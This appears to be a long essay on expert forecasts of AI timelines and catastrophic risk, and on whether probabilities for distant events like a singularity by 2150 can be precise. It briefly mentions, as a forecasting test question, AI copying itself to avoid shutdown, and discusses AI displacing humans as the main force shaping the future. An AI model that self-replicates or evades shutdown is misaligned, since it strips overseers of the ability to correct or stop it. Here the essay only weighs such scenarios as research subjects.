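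Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. They cited a study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of 95 predictions made since 1950. More than a third of these put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all say "in 20 years", they may be choosing a date that is close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check the prediction soon.

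Armstrong and Sotala had also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. They had apparently taken a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority to record whether the person was an expert. Several people, including I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong counted the predictions again by group, 54% of those by AGI researchers and 27% of those by other AI researchers fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, so the clustering is much weaker in the larger field.

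Armstrong and Sotala also argued that current predictions are probably no better than those already proved wrong, because the failed predictions look like the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1995, 2005 and 2015, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2025, all the predictions from 1995 had failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 2005 and the 10-year predictions from 2015. The failed predictions averaged 16.7 years and the whole collection averaged 20, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. Shorter predictions fail first, so if the failed predictions look like the whole collection, the mix must have changed.

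A constant distance also doesn't prove that people ignored the evidence. Someone who is sure that the hazard rate is a constant 3% a year should say "about 23 years" in 1965 and again in 2005. Anyone less sure of the 3% should lower the rate after 40 years without success and give a longer distance.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. It finds that dates from surveys are roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. People who volunteer a prediction seem more excited about AI than those who answer when asked, which is a good reason to prefer surveys.

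### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%, with those from two earlier surveys:

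| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task is 2047, and its date for machines that can do every occupation is 2116. The gap between the two dates has been more than 60 years in all three surveys. Yet an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

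Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have pushed their dates back. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have imagined companies replacing their workers, although they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is plausible, because Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake when they describe the question in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

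Estimates also depended on how respondents were asked to give them. Half gave the years in which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

A date like 2116 also depends on how the researchers processed the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose someone gives a 20% chance within 20 years and 30% within 50, with no estimate for later dates. One standard curve through those points (a Weibull) reaches 50% after 183 years, and another (a lognormal) after 227. A single date also doesn't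 show how much the experts disagreed. When Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of machines being able to do every task. Adding 30 years to the 50% date of 2047 gives at least a 50% × 60%, or 30%, chance of such AI by 2077. Starting from 2116 instead gives at least 30% by 2146. Someone could therefore cite this survey to support a 30% chance of a singularity by 2150, or to argue that 30% is far too low.

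### Months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to get people to change one another's minds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that, at the end, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed".

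The experts disagreed with each other more than the two groups differed from one another. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight.

The organisers also asked members of the public about human extinction. The median probability was 5% among those who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in odds. The two versions also offered different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A member of the organisers' staff later wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That seems likely, since they have more practice with probabilities, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change the median by a factor of 750.

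In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger.

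Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. The participants also did not expect the next few years to settle much. One of the best test questions they found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would reduce a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

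The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

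Part of the convergence comes from the wider definition of disaster. The sceptics must also expect more danger after 2100, or think the added disasters are much more likely than extinction, because a 0.12% risk by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over 1,000 years if the yearly rate stayed constant. Their agreement doesn't show that they know what will happen over the next millennium. Many participants said they were not confident about such distant events, and people who know very little may settle on similar middling numbers.

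### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In their essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past events, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster could also derive it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to using the forecasts for research or private decisions, but they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to citizens burdened by its policies, for example when it restricts the open release of AI models.

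They also argue that a track record cannot help, because scoring barely detects people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first will get the better Brier score.

However, this number is so large because the two people forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a probability below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be far shorter. Scoring can therefore expose the exaggeration in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion stands because we don't have 1,000 independent catastrophes to ask about.

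They suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that happens. But someone who thinks 1% and 1 in a million are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%.

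The selection effects are more plausible, though hard to measure. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to their survey at similar rates, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

One could accept that the numbers are poor but argue that policy doesn't need good ones. A sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This argument holds for cheap precautions and for people who accept a probability of at least 1%. It is weaker for the sceptics' median of 0.12%, or for a costly policy that is worthwhile only if the danger is large.

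Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, argues more modestly that the numbers let people see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both suggestions, since neither requires anyone to choose between 3% and 0.38%. But planners will probably still consider likelihood when they decide which scenarios to fund.

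### Forecasts in 2026

The 2023 survey was still the latest large survey of AI researchers when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. In July 2025, Katja Grace had replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition of AGI covered only work that is mainly non-physical. If such agreement happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

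The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

An earlier survey of the panel asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that reality best matched each of three scenarios for 2030. The institute then reported the experts' average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is not the probability that it will happen. Someone who is certain that the slow scenario will happen could still expect 23% of the panel to choose a different one. The institute corrected its report after the objection.

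Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power. Half the people in the 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI scored expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040, but many of them worked in or near AI safety.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of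 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert.

These forecasts use different definitions, but nearly all put human-level machines well within a century. A forecast for 2150 depends much less on whether such machines arrive in 2030 or 2057 than on what they do afterwards.

### Learning or low resilience

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. A resilient forecast changes little in response to modest evidence, but that year's evidence, which included the launch of ChatGPT, was more than modest. The size of these shifts therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are worthless.

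The shift in the date for occupations also looks larger than it is. The time until the 50% date fell by a little over a third for both tasks and occupations, from 38 years to 24 and from 142 years to 93. Assuming a constant hazard rate, researchers had raised the yearly chance by about half in each case. That is a reasonable response to an eventful year, and it is enough to move a date more than a century away by decades.

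A constant hazard rate also reproduces the survey's 10% dates, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. If we assume the rate stays constant, which nobody can check, we can convert the survey's dates into probabilities for 2150.

| Survey | Every task by 2150 | Every occupation by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90% | 46% |
| 2023 | 97% | 61% |

A year of remarkable news changed these probabilities by 7 and 15 percentage points. Swapping "task" for "occupation" changes the 2023 figure by 36 points. The news is a good reason to revise a forecast, but the wording is not, so the gap between the columns is better evidence of low resilience than the change over the year. The forecast date for occupations is further evidence, because it moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while AI was improving.

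Forecasters' repeated moves in one direction suggest a different fault, which is that they had reacted too slowly. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. Forecasters had underestimated AI on several tests, so they were probably right to move their dates earlier. More recent changes are smaller. In the nine months to May 2026, the panel's average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

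Experts can also say in advance how much they expect new evidence to change their estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The experts therefore expect their estimates for 2100 to depend heavily on AI progress up to 2030. This is coherent, but anyone who uses such an estimate today should expect to replace it by 2030.

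Forecasts of what happens after human-level machines arrive have hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. These forecasts probably stayed the same because nobody has yet seen what follows such machines, so seven years of progress in AI gave researchers little reason to change them, though the steadiness could also be a sign of resilience. The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would arrive.

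## Whether one must have a number at all

The experts in these surveys gave probabilities because they were asked to. Someone not answering a survey could give a range instead, or no probability at all. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may do either.

### Reading a probability from choices

The case for always having a number goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, who measured beliefs by bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a version in which your credence in a claim is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

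Anyone whose prices for bets break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose Nora thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a singularity by 2150, and 60 cents is fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is not. She should be willing to sell both for 90 cents, but she will then owe a dollar whether or not there is a singularity.

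In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. Suppose Nora can choose between a prize if there is a singularity by 2150 and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she chooses the urn when it has 31 red balls and the singularity when it has 29, her credence in a singularity by 2150 is about 30%. Savage proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions choose as if they were maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities. On this view, a minister who spends money preparing for a singularity instead of building sea walls is already relying on a probability, even if the minister would not state one.

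One of Savage's conditions is that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The minister has made only one choice, and if the preparations are worth their cost whenever the chance of a singularity is above 1%, that choice fits a credence of 2%, 30% or 90%. To narrow this down, we would have to ask the minister many questions like Nora's, and the minister may have no settled answers. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Adding a dollar to one of two options makes an indifferent person prefer it, but may leave an undecided person still undecided.

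Some people's choices don't fit any set of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg devised a problem in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think blue is more likely than red. They seem to prefer bets with known odds. Some economists suspect they are just wary of a trick, and some experiments have found the pattern less common than people usually assume.

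Defenders of precise credences can reply that Savage described how people should choose, and that Ellsberg's subjects are making a mistake. This is reasonable, but defenders who say it can no longer claim that everyone who acts already behaves as if they had a number.

### Bets that nobody alive will collect

A bet on 2150 is harder to interpret than a bet on an urn. At a discount rate of 2%, a dollar paid in 2150 is worth about 8.6 cents today, so if Nora's credence in a singularity is 30%, she should pay only about 2.6 cents for a ticket on it. We could correct for the delay by comparing the ticket with a bond that is certain to pay a dollar in 2150. If the ticket is worth 30% as much to her as the bond, her credence would seem to be 30%.

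But this works only if a dollar is worth the same to Nora's heirs with or without a singularity. Suppose a singularity would make them so rich that a dollar was worth a tenth as much. If a dollar without a singularity counts as 1, the ticket is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the bond is worth 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73. The ticket is then worth about 4% as much as the bond, although Nora's credence is still 30%. A ticket on human extinction would be worthless at any credence, because nobody would be left to collect.

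Nora could instead imagine a bet that she would live to collect, in money that kept its value. I think this is a good way to explain what she means by 30%. But the bet is then a thought experiment, so we can no longer point to her actual behaviour as proof that she has the number.

A number inferred from someone's choices may contain almost no information. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. With Savage's method, we could get a number from any passer-by willing to keep choosing between bets on the bag and bets on an urn. We could also have got numbers from the specialists and generalists whom Tetlock asked about nuclear weapons in 1997, but we could not have learned from their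 willingness to bet which group knew more.

### Roser on using the best number available

The philosopher Dominic Roser accepts that many probabilities are poorly supported, but thinks our rule for making decisions should take them into account when they are the best we have. According to a summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference, because we almost always have some degree of belief about the outcomes of a policy. Roser still favours precaution about the climate, but does not think precaution only makes sense when we have no probabilities.

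His view is most persuasive where leaving out a number amounts to choosing one. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, argues that economists may discount future well-being to account for the chance of events, such as extinction, that would make today's choice of policy irrelevant. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. An economist who omits this discount because nobody knows the right rate is calculating as if the chance of extinction were zero.

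Roser's advice is less clear when there are several numbers and none is obviously the best. Davidson's formula can give a 30% or a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2150, depending on the chance assumed for the first year. A policy that is worthwhile only above 25% would be justified under the first figure but not the second. Roser could suggest averaging them, which gives 20%, but weighting them equally is another judgement with little evidence behind it.

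### Elga's two bets

Elga goes further than Roser and argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. He imagines that someone offers you two bets in quick succession on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". You know in advance that you will get both offers, you will learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
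| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Refusing both bets is foolish, because accepting both guarantees $5. Nobody with a precise credence will refuse both, since Bet A is attractive if the credence is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. But if your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems you may refuse either one, and so may end up refusing both.

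Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you, which is the kind of precision you were using a range to avoid. You could narrow your range whenever you act, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could adopt a rule against refusing Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not you were offered Bet A.

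Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others found a rule for imprecise credences that does forbid refusing both bets. Elga has acknowledged this, although Bradley and Steele think the rule gives odd results in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a similar argument would show that nobody can reasonably be undecided between two goods that are hard to compare, which seems too strong.

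The long wait until 2150 does not weaken Elga's argument, because someone who holds both bets on a singularity is certain to receive $5 in 2150 and could sell that right today for about 43 cents. But even if his conclusion is right, it does not determine which number to have. Elga says that different precise credences may be reasonable on the same evidence, so his argument is compatible with one perfectly rational person giving a singularity a 3% chance and another giving it 60%.

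### Sets of probabilities

Supporters of imprecise credences, such as the philosopher James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. If a coin is known to be fair, the set for heads contains only 50%, but if nothing is known about the coin's bias, the set covers everything from 0 to 100%. Using a single probability of 50% in both cases would hide this difference.

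In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder mentions the claim that exactly four millimetres of rain will fall in Paris on 3 April 2237. It seems obvious that our evidence doesn't support any precise credence in this. A singularity by 2150 is perhaps a better example, since we have long rainfall records for Paris and nothing comparable for singularities.

The trouble comes when the committee tries to learn. Suppose we toss the coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and get 500 heads. Each member updates in the usual way, and most move towards 50%. But a member's starting opinion can be as stubborn as if it came from earlier tosses that never took place. A member who starts as if they had already seen 4,009 heads and one tail will now give the next toss a

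(4,009 + 500)/(4,010 + 1,000) = 90%

chance of heads. Another member, who starts with the reverse, will give it 10%. If we allow every possible starting opinion, there will always be members stubborn enough to give any answer we like, so the range still runs from 0 to 100%. A million tosses would not narrow it either. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Excluding members with extreme starting opinions does not solve the problem. Even if we allow only those who start between 10% and 90%, a member who starts as if they had seen 5,500 heads and 1,000 tails begins at 85% and ends at 80%. Vallinder proves that every value inside the starting range remains some member's opinion, however many tosses we observe. Limiting how stubborn the members can be does help.

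| Most imaginary tosses allowed | Range after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 25% to 75% |
| 10,000 | 5% to 95% |
| No limit | 0 to 100% |

But someone has to choose the limit, and the evidence doesn't determine it. The same is true of a singularity. If we allow every first-year chance and every degree of resilience in Davidson's method, the chance of human-level machines in the next 100 years can be anything from almost 0 to almost 100%, and another century without success would not change that range. Davidson's limits on these two inputs narrow it to about 9% to 37%.

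Joyce accepts inertia for the coin. He says that if you really know nothing about its bias, you also know nothing about how the tosses should change your mind. Vallinder replies that the problem affects almost every claim. If people must begin life with every credence that their evidence does not exclude, they can never narrow their range for any claim unless their evidence logically settles it. They could not, for example, become confident that the sun will rise tomorrow.

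Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, tries to solve the problem with rules for the set as a whole. Vallinder suggests giving some members more weight than others, or accepting that the choice of starting set is partly subjective. Weights would make it possible to learn from evidence, but someone would have to choose the starting weights. I think the honest defence of a range is just that 9% to 37% goes less far beyond the evidence than 21% does.

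### Suspending judgement

If the limits of a range are also partly arbitrary, one might give no answer at all. Defenders of precise credences often reply that 50% is the right way to express complete ignorance, but that figure depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we treat "singularity by 2150" and "no singularity by 2150" as equally likely, a singularity gets 50%. If we instead give equal probability to each of Vinge's four routes to a singularity and to no singularity, it gets 80%.

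The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose all we know about average economic growth over the next century is that it will be between 1% and 4% a year. If we treat all growth rates in that range as equally likely, the chance of growth below 2% is one in three. But we could also describe growth by the time the economy takes to double, which is roughly 70 years divided by the percentage rate. The doubling time is then between 17.5 and 70 years, and growth below 2% means a doubling time above 35 years. If we treat all doubling times in that range as equally likely, the chance of growth below 2% is two in three. Chandler uses a puzzle of this kind to argue that nobody can suspend judgement properly with a precise credence.

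It seems possible to suspend judgement without settling on 50%. Someone who does so can still say that a singularity by 2200 is at least as likely as one by 2150, and can turn down bets on either. Choosing between acts that may affect the distant future is harder to avoid, because doing nothing may affect it too.

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about the distant effects of our actions. Helping someone across a road may change which people meet, and so who is born centuries later. We have no reason to expect this to be better or worse than the alternative, and Greaves thinks we can reasonably ignore it. Giving people bed nets to prevent malaria is different, because we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects, and we don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, bed nets may change the size of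 future populations, which could help or harm later generations.

Suppose the nets do 10 units of good now, and their distant effects are worth +100 units if population growth turns out to be beneficial and −100 if it does not. If p is the probability that it is beneficial, the expected value of the nets is

10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90

Another charity does 1 unit of good and has no distant effects. If p is 50%, the nets are worth 10 units and are the better choice, but if p is 45%, they are worth nothing and the other charity is better. If we can say only that p is between 30% and 70%, the nets are worth between −30 and +50 units, and we can't say which charity is better. Making the nets slightly more effective wouldn't change that, whereas it would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent between the two charities. This is how Kaplan distinguishes being undecided from being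 indifferent.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen concludes from cases like this that if we have imprecise credences and care about all consequences equally, we may have no reason to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Tarsney sets this worry aside by assuming precise probabilities in his calculations about the distant future. *Should you go with your best guess?* takes it seriously and argues that the case for always having determinate beliefs is weak.

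A precise credence offers a way out. An EA Forum user who posted a summary of Elga's article in July 2026, titled *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, agrees with Elga and so is not worried by arguments that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action. Someone with a p of exactly 50% can choose the nets, but if they have no reason to prefer 50% to 45%, their choice rests on a difference they cannot defend. People who find Mogensen's conclusion absurd may do better to appeal to the children the nets will save, whose claim on us does not depend on p.

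### Two credences of 50%

People can also keep a precise credence and say how much evidence it rests on. In 1921 Keynes pointed out that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of the evidence. A credence based on a lot of evidence usually changes less when more arrives, so its resilience to new evidence is a practical, if imperfect, guide to weight.

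Suppose Omar gives a 50% chance of heads to a coin he knows is fair. He also gives 50% to an event in 2150 that nobody has studied, and expects that a month of research would move him to 20% or 80%, with equal probability. He is coherent, because 20% and 80% average to his current 50%.

The difference matters if he has time to do the research. Suppose someone offers him a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the event happens, and he could sell the ticket at its expected value without waiting until 2150. If he has to decide now, the ticket has an expected profit of zero, just like a similar ticket on the coin. If he does the research first, he will buy the ticket at 80%, for an expected profit of $30, and refuse it at 20%. The research is therefore worth $15 to him, but it would not improve a bet on the coin.

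If he must decide immediately, resilience gives him no reason to prefer the coin. Those who prefer known odds think this leaves something out, and may represent his belief about 2150 by a range. But the width of a range does not reliably measure the weight of evidence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased. We then have a good deal of evidence but still a wide range.

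Resilience can mislead too. The committee member with 4,009 imaginary heads has a very resilient credence, based on nothing. In another of Elga's examples, we should be close to 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anything we could learn would move us from 50%, yet we have almost no evidence about the answer. Omar should therefore report how far he expects his credence to move and why.

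Dasgupta's warning applies to people who treat a credence as knowledge because it appears in a model. He wrote that we don't know what the probabilities are, and Ramsey, Savage, Roser and Elga could all agree with him about world income in 2200, because their arguments are about whether people have credences, whether those credences should be precise, and whether to use them. Someone can have a credence about 2200 without knowing anything about it beyond what the words mean. Dasgupta himself presumably had some credence in a climate disaster, however vague, since he was open to spending more than Stern.

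## Deciding when the probabilities say little

Someone with only a rough idea of an event's probability can sometimes still tell what to do. Suppose an act costs 1 unit and yields 50 if the event occurs. If the event's probability is p, the expected gain is 50p − 1, so the act is worth doing whenever p is above 2%. A person who can say only that the probability is between 3% and 20% should act, because the expected gain across that range runs from 0.5 to 9 units. Paying experts for a better estimate would be a waste of money unless it might fall below 2%.

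If the range runs from 0.1% to 20%, the expected gain is anywhere from −0.95 to 9, so the range doesn't settle whether to act. It is only slightly wider than the other range, but it includes the 2% threshold. To justify acting, the person needs a reason to think the probability is above 2%, but doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 15%. The person could also look for a less costly version of the act. If one costing less than 0.05 had the same yield, it would be worth doing at every probability in the range.

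Many decisions about the distant future offer no such cheap option. People have proposed several methods for making these decisions, and all but the crudest need some probabilities, or something very similar.

### Folding the unknowns into a discount rate

Under Mintz-Woo's proposal, economists comparing climate policies may discount future well-being for the chance of an event if the event meets two conditions. Its probability must not depend on anything in their model, and once it has happened, the value of everything afterwards must be the same whichever policy people chose. Extinction caused by an engineered virus would qualify, because an earlier carbon tax would not affect well-being after humans were extinct. An ordinary plague would not qualify, because the harm it does depends on the size of the population, which climate policy may have changed.

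The philosopher John Broome would prefer economists to list every scenario with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would rank the policies the same way as discounting, but points out that economists who use a discount rate don't have to say how bad extinction is. Extinction has the same value under every policy, so that value cancels out of the comparison.

The method still needs the probability of extinction. Mintz-Woo approvingly quotes Dasgupta's warning about horizons of 100 to 200 years, and treats the next 50 to 100 years as a period of risk, in which people can assign probabilities. He notes that many climate models stop at 2100 anyway. His estimate has three parts.

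| Event | Yearly rate | His rough figure for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from causes other than climate | 0.1% | 10% |
| People leave Earth for other planets | 0.01% | 1% |
| People stay on Earth, but climate policy no longer affects them | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total | 0.12% | |

He took the first rate from Stern and chose the other two himself. At 0.12% a year, well-being a century from now counts 89% as much as well-being today.

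Mintz-Woo also gives a range for the extinction rate, from 0.05% to 0.42% a year, and says that it corresponds to a chance of about 5% to 50% by the end of 2100. The upper figure is wrong. The article appeared in 2019, and over the next 81 years a rate of 0.42% gives

1 − 0.9958⁸¹ ≈ 29%

A 50% chance of extinction by 2100 requires an extinction rate of about 0.85% a year. With the two smaller rates added, well-being a century away counts for 64% as much as well-being today if the extinction rate is 0.42% a year, but only 42% as much if it is 0.85%.

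Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests keeping the same rate after 2100. Any particular year is an arbitrary boundary between risk and uncertainty, so we should expect a gradual shift from one to the other. He is not sure this is justified, because the rate was based on probabilities that people don't have for later years. The gradual shift is a good reason not to change the rate suddenly in 2101, but it gives little support for keeping the same rate for thousands of years.

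*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, applies Stern's 0.1% annual extinction risk far beyond the first century. At that rate, humanity has a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000, figures the essay's author considers much too low. Asteroids remain a danger for as long as people are exposed to them, but other dangers may pass. If superintelligent machines are dangerous mainly when they first arrive, people who survive their arrival may be fairly safe afterwards.

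The essay also cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who thinks annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should give humanity about a 95% chance of surviving a century, which is close to the 90% that Stern's rate implies. They should also give it about an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is about 4,000 times as high as Stern's rate implies.

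The essay's author would give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was just a subjective judgement. Such a judgement is good enough for rejecting the constant rate, because even 0.5% is about 110 times the chance of surviving 10,000 years that the constant rate implies.

### Hard to estimate or negligible

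A singularity would belong in the third row of Mintz-Woo's table. He considered futures in which advanced AI or a singularity frees people from environmental limits, for example by letting them move their minds onto computers. He mentioned surveys that gave human-level AI a 50% chance by some date between 2035 and 2050, but thought we should not take them seriously because people tend to predict that AI will arrive 15 to 25 years after they make the prediction. He gave these futures a negligible probability. The 1% in the table is for futures in which people shelter from the climate in something like a dome.

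This judgement looks worse in 2026. Grace had already shown that part of the evidence for it came from a misread spreadsheet. AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters expected, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI about an 80% chance of arriving this century.

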